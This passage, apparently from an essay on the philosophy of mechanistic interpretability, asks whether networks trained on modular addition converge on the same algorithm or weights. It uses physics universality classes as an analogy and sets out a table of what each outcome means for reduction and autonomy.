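Physicists also test whether two materials are in the same class by imagining a parameter, *λ*, that gradually turns one into the other. They are if the behaviour near the critical point keeps the same form throughout, apart from a change of units. Zhong and colleagues' attention rate is a parameter of this kind, but the result depends on what is measured. Their two tests suggest two classes, while later measurements of which sums most excite the neurons suggest one. Interpretability researchers don't yet have an agreed quantity to compare, as physicists do with the exponent *β*.

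A complete explanation of convergence would support the algorithm's autonomy in a useful sense, because someone could predict which algorithm a network will learn without knowing its seed. It wouldn't block reduction, because it would describe how training changes weights and so meet Franklin's demand that lower-level facts justify leaving the details out.

### Possible outcomes

The table below covers networks of one kind that perform the same task. "Same weights" means the same apart from the order of the neurons. Networks trained on modular addition mostly belong in the second row.

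| Algorithm | Weights | Reduction | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The capacity reduces locally to one pattern of weights. | Within this kind of network, there is no ontological autonomy. The higher-level description may still be simpler and apply more widely. |
| Same | Different | The capacity reduces locally to the algorithm. The algorithm reduces to the weights only if one lower-level description fits them all. | The algorithm is not identical to any one set of weights. |
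| Different | Different | Reduction has to proceed one group of networks, or one network, at a time. | The capacity is not identical to any one algorithm. Studying circuits can still be informative, but findings carry over less often. |
| Different | Same | This can't happen if the weights fix the algorithm. It can seem to happen when one network fits several interpretations. | Nothing follows until researchers agree on what counts as running an algorithm. |
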